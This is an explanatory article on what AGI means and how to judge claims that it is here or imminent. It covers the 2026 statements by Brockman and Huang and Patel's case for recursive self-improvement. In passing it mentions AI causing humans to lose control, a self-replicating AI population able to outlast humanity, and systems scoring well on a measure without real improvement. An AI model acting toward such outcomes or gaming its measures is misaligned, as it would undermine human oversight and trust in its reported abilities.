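# Is AI Converging on Artificial General Intelligence? How to Judge Claims That It Is Imminent

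## What AGI means, and what it would mean to converge on it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth and competence of human thinking. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one kind of job, such as playing chess, filtering spam or predicting the shapes of proteins. General machine intelligence has been an aim of the field since the 1950s, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, makes AGI the focus of its mission. Nobody has settled how broad or how competent a system must be to qualify, so the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was close, Musser replied in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it had arrived years before by some older definitions, and that current systems still lack essential faculties by others.

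### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used it for AI that is at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace people in nearly any phase of "industrial or military operations", from running a mine to planning a battle. Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain.

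That paper had little influence on the vocabulary. The term in use today began as a suggestion for a book title. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on broadly capable AI in about 2002 when he asked friends for something better than the working title, "Real AI". He explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that the working title was too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". (*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg, dates this to 2001.) Goertzel did not love the phrase and conceded that "general" was a flaw in it, because every real intelligence is better at some problems than at others.

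The term caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces its appeal to frustration with projects such as IBM's Deep Blue, which had mastered chess but could do nothing else. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone working on more limited problems. The idea included learning from the start, and the book that carried the name described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could learn to solve problems "they didn't know about at the time of their creation".

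The meaning of AGI has changed since then, and physical skill dropped out early. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, but robots kept failing at laundry and doorknobs. According to Mitchell, AGI came to stand for cognitive tasks, then for whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Companies then took up the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI by the work a system could do. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor learning. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a sample definition that requires AI to perform every human cognitive skill "better than the smartest humans". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence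 or something about consciousness.

OpenAI has recently used the term "AGI" less. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new statement of principles that gives more space to current concerns, though OpenAI's *Our principles* still commits the company to working with "other AGI efforts" on safety where necessary.

### Four families of definition

Most definitions of AGI in serious use are based on the value of the work a system can do, how efficiently it learns, its profile of mental abilities, or how it ranks against skilled people.

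The economic definition comes from OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay of early 2026, takes this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job. The definition is attractive because it judges AI by a standard outside the laboratory. But Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, point out that some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price, and that a system produces economic value only once it is deployed, which law or custom may prevent even if it can do the job. The wording is also loose, since "most" work could mean most occupations, hours or wages, and it is unclear whether physical work, which makes up a large share, counts. Morris and colleagues infer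 that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can achieve any level of skill at a known task by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person needs a general ability to learn in order to become excellent at chess, but a chess program may lack that ability because its programmers supplied the skill. Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system already knew, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks were from both. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and become equally good at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. A test of final skill would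 rank them equally, but Chollet's measure would put the first far ahead.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of tests built on this idea, turns it into a threshold. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans" and calls the economic definition a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) more cautiously argues that efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence, but that the everyday notion probably includes more. A machine that did every office job well, after reading far more than any person could, might meet OpenAI's definition of AGI but not Chollet's.

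The third family borrows from human testing. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. To test for this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities based on more than a century of statistical analysis of test results. They take ten broad abilities from it, give each 10% of the total score, and adapt human tests to machines. A score of 100% means AGI. They graded OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores below are out of date.

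| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems, planning, inferring what others think | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
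| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The unevenness in these columns is called jaggedness. AI systems outperform experts at some tasks and do worse than ordinary people at others. The row of zeros covers tasks as simple as summarizing the ending of a story the user shared yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide this kind of gap by having a model reread a very long transcript, but that this stops working for tasks that build up over days or weeks.

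The scores are less exact than they look. Graders work by hand from descriptions and examples, so different people could reach different totals. The theory behind the ten abilities is independent of any AI company, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that whoever applies it still chooses how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and add them up. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that full marks would require mastery of everything tested, which puts the bar above the level of an ordinary graduate.

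Burnell and colleagues also propose a profile of a system's abilities, but they don't combine the results into a total score. Their ten faculties overlap with those in the table but also include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). For each faculty, they would place a system at a percentile among adults who have at least finished secondary school. So far this is a plan for measurement, because the profiles they show are of hypothetical systems and they say several faculties lack good tests.

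Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, supply the fourth family, a grid that rates systems on performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "No AI". "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. Generality separates narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to earn it, so excelling at a few doesn't raise its rating. The rating depends only on what a system can do, not on how it works or whether anyone has deployed it. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" best matched most earlier ideas of AGI.

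They do not specify which tasks a system must pass or what share of them, saying only that the share would be very high and probably below 100%. The system is compared with "skilled adults", which means people fluent in English for English writing and presumably lawyers for law. Todd defends this choice by arguing that employers do not hire people at random. But it is a much harder test than a comparison with everyone who finished school, so the same model can pass the easier test and fail this one.

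### Breadth and level

Whatever its gaps, the grid correctly separates the range of things a system can do from how well it does them. A pocket calculator beats every human at long division and can do almost nothing else, though Morris and colleagues do not count calculator software as AI. They rate Deep Blue as "Exceptional" and the modern chess engine Stockfish as "Superhuman", but classify both as narrow, since each plays only chess. Early language models such as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a wide range but performed poorly. GPT-2 would attempt a poem, a translation or a sum, and did most of them badly.

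People who emphasize breadth can date AGI very early. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that it came "when we started to have language", meaning with the first large language models. Those who also require competence, as Morris and colleagues do, answer that a model that can write code but is not reliably correct is not yet general in the sense that matters.

The grid has only two columns for breadth, but breadth comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, attributes this objection to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), which proposed five grades of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

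### Superintelligence and economic transformation

Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best human experts in virtually every field. In the grid, it is general AI at the "Superhuman" level, three levels above "Competent AGI". Goertzel and other early users of the term AGI expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, since in his words "the human level is an arbitrary point", but they kept the two terms separate. How long that step would take depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI, which improves the research further. Hendrycks and colleagues use the label "Recursive AI" for a system that could carry out all of AI research without human input, and they note that strategically important kinds of AI may come before or after AGI.

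AGI also differs from "transformative AI", which Todd, citing the analyst Holden Karnofsky, defines as AI that causes social and economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution. A system superb at scientific research but poor at most other jobs might cause such change without being general. A general system might also fail to cause it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observe that generality alone does not transform a society; a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to complementary inventions. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the name "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, which goes well beyond their definition of AGI. They also object to defining AGI by a profit figure, because a product such as the iPhone can bring in billions without being generally intelligent.

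### How developers build frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Each is a very large network of adjustable numbers. Developers first train the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, changing the numbers slightly after each error. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, on people's preferences between answers, and on mathematics or programming problems where a computer can check the result and reward success. After that, the numbers normally stay fixed. The model can still use information it is given, but by default it lacks continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting skills and knowledge from experience after training.

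An agent is a model set up to pursue a task over many steps. Software gives the model a goal, carries out the action it chooses, such as running code or opening a web page, then returns the result and prompts it for the next action. In a test, this software is called the harness, and it also controls the model's memory, tools and number of attempts. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the model and harness together, since that is what people will use. They admit it is odd that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator.

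### Three senses of "converging"

Someone who says AI is converging on AGI may mean that AI is approaching human ability across tasks, that a single training method works for more and more of those tasks, or that informed people are coming to agree. Any of these could happen without the others.

Evidence that the gap between machines and people is closing has to compare them on the same tasks, under the same conditions, over a range wide enough to include what machines do worst. By ARC Prize's (2025) standard, AGI is here when nobody can find tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. An average score is a poor guide to that because it can rise while some gaps stay the same. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the distance to full marks fell from 73 points to 43, but the scores for memory storage, retrieval and speed did not change. A system that never improved on storage could not pass 90, whatever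 its other scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia. The largest remaining gap is therefore a better guide than the average. Morris and colleagues also note that it is easier to show that a system falls short of a level than that it has reached it. A few things that people can typically do and the system cannot are enough to show that it falls short, but no finite list of passes quite proves that it has reached the level.

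A list of high scores cannot show whether one training recipe covers ever more tasks. Programs that beat people at poker, chess and Go did not lead to a general player because, as ARC Prize recalls, researchers had to design and build a new system for each game. Language models broke that pattern. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting text is a special kind of task because a machine that masters it gains a wider capacity. Chollet's point about skill gained from training data gives a reason for doubt. If developers extend a model to each new field by collecting thousands of worked examples from that field, the recipe is uniform but the generality still comes from the developers. Deciding between these views requires evidence on how much new data, design and human labour each new field needs, and on how well models do at tasks nobody prepared them for. A single recipe that covered many tasks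 would not necessarily reach human level, as GPT-2 showed, and a company could in principle reach human level without one by wiring together many specialist programs.

The evidence for growing agreement among informed people is repeated surveys or forecasts that hold the definition of AGI fixed and show the spread of answers narrowing. A shift in the average is not enough. Holding the definition fixed is hard. Todd reports that only about 70% of people at the largest AI conference seemed to know what the letters AGI stand for. Morris and colleagues place the AGI that Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 at "Emerging" and the AGI of OpenAI's charter nearer to "Exceptional", three levels up. Two researchers using those definitions could accept every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI, or could both predict AGI by 2030 and expect very different machines.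 Even real agreement is evidence about the machines only to the extent that people reached it independently, because experts who have all watched the same demonstrations can come to share the same mistaken view.

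## The view that AGI is already here

In September 2026, two prominent executives announced within days of each other that AGI had arrived, but gave few reasons. Several researchers had been arguing at length for much the same conclusion since 2023. Their argument is the one critics have to answer, although the announcements drew most of the attention.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model at the time, on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, briefed reporters that day and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The rest of his remarks were more guarded. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, quotes him as saying "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and that it would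 be reasonable to call Astra the first such model. He said he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but it had come in bits and pieces. His firmest statement, reported by the Washington Post and quoted in Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, was "I think we're there", though he said readers could decide for themselves whether Astra qualified.

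He was vaguer in an interview he recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said either Astra or the model just before or after it would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

Brockman did not define AGI on either occasion. At the briefing he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) attributes OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" to him, but the phrase does not appear in his quoted remarks. He came closest to a criterion in the interview, where he said that the real question is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, however its memory works.

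Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". The Next Web reports that Huang also congratulated OpenAI, said it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and promised 400,000 more. He did not define AGI or offer a test for it, and he has a commercial interest in the claim because Nvidia sells the chips.

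It was Huang's second declaration of the year (TechSpot, 2026). In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Field, 2026). That time Fridman had supplied a definition, an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang took this to include a company that soon failed. He imagined an agent producing an app that became hugely popular for a short time, then put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Field thought he "seemed to slightly walk back the claim". Building a billion-dollar company is an odd standard for general intelligence, since hardly any humans have done it and one lucky product might be enough.

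### Whether OpenAI declared AGI

Reports conflict on whether OpenAI has said AGI is here. Axios attributed "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI in a headline, and Live Science later did much the same in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Gizmodo described the company as "not quite declaring AGI", which fits the record better.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the letters "AGI" only in the name of a benchmark, ARC-AGI. The company's official X account also avoided the term. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he did not say yes. He said the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told another podcast shortly before that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term". Information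 Age reports that he nevertheless thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and saw no significance in declaring it.

OpenAI's president gave his personal opinion at an official press briefing, and its chief executive had partly agreed beforehand, but the company itself did not declare AGI.

### The researchers' argument

Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had supplied "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. That complaint about Huang is fair, but it doesn't apply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had set out their reasons in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), an essay in the magazine Noema. They argued that frontier language models can discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work in many languages and take up a new task from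 instructions or a few examples. They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that historians recognize as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though it was slow and unreliable and later machines far outdid it.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues went further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a comment that Nature published in February 2026. They argued that current systems have human-level general intelligence by any reasonable standard, including the one the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950.

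The combined case begins with the claim that generality comes in degrees, so a system can have gaps and still be general, just as people have general intelligence although no one masters every field. Machines have also passed tests, above all Turing's, that people proposed before they knew which machines would pass them. On this view, anyone who still refuses to call these machines AGI is either asking more of machines than of people or raising the standard each time a machine meets it.

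### Generality in degrees

Critics can accept, as Todd does, that generality comes in degrees and that any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Todd still thinks the human level is the natural cut-off, because an AI with a narrower range than a person remains a tool that makes people more productive, while one that could do almost everything a person can do would be more like an addition to the workforce. Such an AI might bring explosive economic growth or cause humans to lose control over events.

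The idea is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to ENIAC. A general-purpose computer can run any program given enough time and memory, and a machine either has that property or lacks it, so historians can name the first one. If general intelligence comes in degrees, there may be no comparable first, and "already here" can only mean "past the point where I would draw the line". The comparison also assumes that language models need only more of what they already have, just as later computers had more speed and memory than ENIAC. Critics who think something else is missing would reject that assumption.

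### Human gaps and machine gaps

The point about human limits is a good objection to the most demanding definitions, such as those requiring a machine to beat the best person at every mental skill. Forrester makes a related complaint that Marcus helped write a definition based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, but answered Huang with ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

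Todd objects instead that AI lacks common skills. Early in 2026 he listed things at which it was worse than *almost all* people: managing a project that lasts more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom; finding its way around by sight; dealing with someone who is trying to cheat it; judging how confident to be; and learning from experience over more than about a week. A physicist who knows no Mandarin can still do all of these. People also have different gaps, and most can fill a given gap by studying, whereas all the leading models shared the failures on Todd's list. The fact that nobody masters everything therefore excuses AI's lack of rare expertise but not these failures.

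Lists like this go out of date quickly. Todd wrote his before Astra, and it included simple web navigation as something models often failed at. Brockman told reporters that Astra can fill out forms and move across web pages "often at superhuman speed", and in OpenAI's demonstration video it searched for food and booked a tennis court while doing other work. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, still expects Astra to fail at some simple tasks, though he named none. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there were no "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at".

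Defenders of this view sometimes reply that models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right software around them. Todd doubts this because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in basic skill. He adds that even if the defenders were right, building that software is a large part of creating AGI, and AGI does not exist until someone has built it.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had a similar exchange over OpenAI's economic definition. The policy writer Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met that definition. Cotra replied in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the model could not do some useful mental jobs, such as running a vending machine at a profit. One such failure proves little, since a system could fail at many jobs and still outperform people at "most" valuable work. But Cotra attributed the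 failure to broader weaknesses. She wrote that agents lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and so do worse on long, open-ended projects even where they beat experts at single tasks. This is a stronger objection, because such projects make up a great deal of paid work.

It is harder than it should be to tell whether Astra has changed this. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials left out results on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work.

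### The tests that machines have passed

In Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which they told to play a particular kind of person. The judges took the model for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real people. For decades many people would have accepted that result as proof of machine intelligence, which is awkward for anyone who now says the test never mattered.

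The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists many proposed tests besides Turing's. One is the coffee test of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Another is the employment test of the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, which measures whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid to do. Astra has no body, so it cannot try the coffee test, and the employment test raises the same doubts as OpenAI's definition. Machines have passed the tests that rely on conversation and written answers, but whether that is enough depends on which tests one counts.

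Even the organizations that run newer tests do not treat a pass as proof of AGI. Astra scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 under one of two test set-ups, but ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Walsh thinks no single test will probably ever be enough, because AGI is supposed to be general. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that Astra has not achieved AGI on the public evidence, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition or measure equally undermines a confident claim that Astra falls short of AGI.

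### Originality and learning

Some critics care less about test scores than about abilities that tests may miss. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, argued in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that language models mostly recombine what is in their training data and lack the originality of human thinkers.

This objection is now much weaker. OpenAI reports that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart. The best bound had stood at 246 for over a decade before the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Astra also improved part of a result on unusually large gaps between primes, which nobody had done in more than 80 years. Those proofs were not in its training data. A narrower form of the objection still holds, because mathematicians had already posed both problems, so the proofs don't show that Astra can decide which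 new questions are worth asking.

The dispute about learning is less settled. Turing's 1950 paper proposed his famous test and also a "child machine" that a teacher would train with rewards and punishments. Brockman told Stratechery that this second idea struck him when he first read it. His interviewer suggested that AGI might really mean a model that can learn continuously. Brockman considered it a detail whether a model stores memories in its parameters or in notes it writes for itself. He said that two years earlier people would have insisted that models needed to take in very long texts at once, but a simple scratchpad had gone "unreasonably far".

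Astra extends this method. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can keep notes through a long job and search its earlier messages. Previous models repeatedly summarized their history and lost details, such as why a repair had failed. Keeping notes clearly helps with facts, but it is less clear that it works for skills, since a person can have excellent notes on playing the violin and still be unable to play. In Brockman's example, OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions that showed its models how to do things at the company, and many of these now make Astra perform worse because it finds better methods unaided. This is good evidence that Astra generalizes better than its predecessors, but the improvement came with a new model, so the example does not show that a model already in use had learned from its work.

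### What a fixed definition settles

Much of the disagreement goes away once people say which standard they mean.

| Standard | Does current AI meet it? |
|---|---|
| At least unskilled human performance across a wide range of mental tasks | Yes, since 2023 |
| Passing for a person in written conversation | Yes |
| Matching the median skilled adult at most mental tasks | Todd said no in early 2026; disputed since Astra |
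| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Todd and Cotra said no in early 2026; no GDPval result in Astra's launch materials |
| No tasks left that are easy for people and hard for AI | Walsh expects Astra to fail some |

The factual disagreement, in the lower three rows, is over whether the newest models still fail at things most people can do, and whether written notes can substitute for learning on the job. Researchers could settle much of this by testing Astra and its successors on Todd's list over weeks instead of hours.

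Cotra wrote that she wouldn't fight hard with anyone who wanted to say that AGI exists, but she proposed a different milestone. It would be reached when a population of AI systems had the chips, power plants and robots to keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. In early 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She guessed that many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast "absolutely crazy".

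## The view that it is a few years away or less

Someone can think today's AI is well short of AGI and still expect AGI very soon. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, came to this position from a more sceptical one. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he called the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that training models on tasks with checkable answers would be doomed if developers were close to a machine that learned like a person.

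In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says he has changed his mind and now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He calls that superintelligence, and it would satisfy almost any definition of AGI.

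### Patel's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. AI now solves well-scoped problems with checkable answers as well as experts do, or better.
2. AI research consists largely of such problems.
3. Once AI does that research, years of progress will fit into one.
4. The resulting systems will match the best experts in every field.

The idea that AI could design better AI goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and so set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good assumed a machine that already surpassed people at every intellectual activity, whereas Patel starts with one that is excellent at AI research and mediocre elsewhere. Patel therefore also has to explain how the narrow skill becomes general.

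Patel's evidence for premise 1 is mathematics, where AI has produced hundreds of important results and solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either. That is a fair defense of premise 1, which is only about problems somebody has already posed. But the premise also requires AI's success to extend from proofs to machine-learning experiments, which cost more to check and give noisier answers.

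To support premise 2, Patel argues that mathematicians want understanding, so they value a new theory more than a pile of settled conjectures, while AI companies want any recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if no one can explain it. He thinks much of the available progress will come from persistence and from connecting known ideas. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers already knew of its main ingredient before it was published in 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented it two years earlier. A tireless machine might well have found it sooner. But the right combination of ingredients is easy to see in hindsight, and researchers at the time had many to choose from.

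Premise 2 therefore holds only if inexpensive measurements track what the companies want, small experiments predict how full-sized models will behave, and the remaining work, such as choosing a direction, doesn't hold everything else up. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), another of Patel's podcasts, that a model can write far more code than a person without making its user 100 times as productive, because the work gets stuck wherever the model's judgement is weak. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan likewise expects people to keep the "interstitial tasks", the work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

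Premise 3 is the boldest. Patel imagines one year bringing as much progress as there was between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026. He argues that AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies. METR, an independent AI evaluator, found that the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had doubled within a year. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Among OpenAI's researchers, the heaviest tenth of users increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. Spending measures how much researchers use AI, though, and is a poor measure of what they get from it.

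Fitting six years of progress into one also requires nearly every step of research to get faster. If more than a sixth of the time is spent on things AI cannot shorten, such as waiting for a training run to finish, a sixfold speed-up is impossible even if everything else takes no time. Better AI might avoid this limit by needing fewer or smaller runs. It would also have to keep finding improvements after the easy ones had been found.

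Premise 4 requires gains in AI research to spread to fields where answers are hard to check and data are scarce. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that faster research at Anthropic is no evidence of this, so it gives no reason to change their mind to someone who already thought progress would stall for lack of data from other fields. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel that in such a stall AI might become superb at whatever people turn into a benchmark or a training exercise, while a gap between exercises and the real world persists. Millidge thinks this unlikely, because training on exercises already produces some wider ability.

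### The objections Patel answers

Jim, one of the readers Patel answered on November 24 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), used AI in his job every day and said he saw no sign of such improvement. Patel conceded that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos. He claims that progress in one narrow field, AI research, would improve AI at everything else, just as GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at nearly every task. Jim's experience therefore doesn't refute the argument, but Patel can't cite ordinary office work as evidence for it either.

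Cindy Wu made a more technical objection. To improve a system against a measure, someone first has to define the measure, and a careless definition lets the system score well without getting better at what people wanted. Wu thinks that turning vague goals into sound measures is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered with a list of measures:

- how well a model predicts text it has not seen;
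- how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game;
- how many open mathematical problems it solves;
- how fast a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

He added that good learning methods tend to be general. Researchers built the transformer to translate languages, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

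The measures are better than Wu suggests, but they are not equally useful. Text prediction is easy to measure exactly, but a model can become very good at it and still learn nothing lasting after training. The video-game test is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning. Passing the relativity test would be impressive, but each attempt would require training a new model from scratch.

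Patel's co-host, Max Farrens, then asked where the data would come from. Patel had studied this with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better designs did. The data had improved mostly because people filtered it better and generated better artificial text. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in any other field, so AI that replaced them could too.

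That is useful evidence about pre-training, but companies also buy practice tasks for later stages of training. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a $10 billion industry that hires experts to build these tasks. To teach a model about cross-border leveraged buyouts, for example, a data company pays someone who has done them to design realistic documents, a task and criteria for success. If every field needs this, automating AI researchers won't remove the need for outside experts, though the post suggests that agents could do some of the work, including interviewing the experts.

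### The argument from trends

Another argument for short timelines is that several measures have risen steadily for years and will reach human level soon if they keep rising. This argument doesn't depend on AI taking over research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relies on scaling laws, the regular relationship between the computing power used in training and a model's performance. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes that if the laws hold "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

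The argument from trends assumes that computing power will keep growing and that further progress will bring the abilities models still lack. Patel said in Bankless' *The Scaling Era of AI is Here*, a 2025 interview, that computing power could not keep growing fourfold a year beyond about 2028 to 2030. Better algorithms can make up for some of the slowdown. If a company doubles its computing power and also halves the amount needed for a given result, it has in effect four times as much. But people have to keep finding those algorithms unless AI does it for them, in which case the argument from trends becomes Patel's argument.

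Another trend is the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures by how long they take people. In MIT CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a speaker assumed that this length would keep doubling every seven months and projected that AI would complete a full day's intellectual work with a 50% success rate in early 2027. The speaker found this fairly compelling "if you believe in straight lines on log plots".

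The line has since become steeper. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) lowered their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Over two years, task length grows about elevenfold if it doubles every seven months and 64-fold if it doubles every four.

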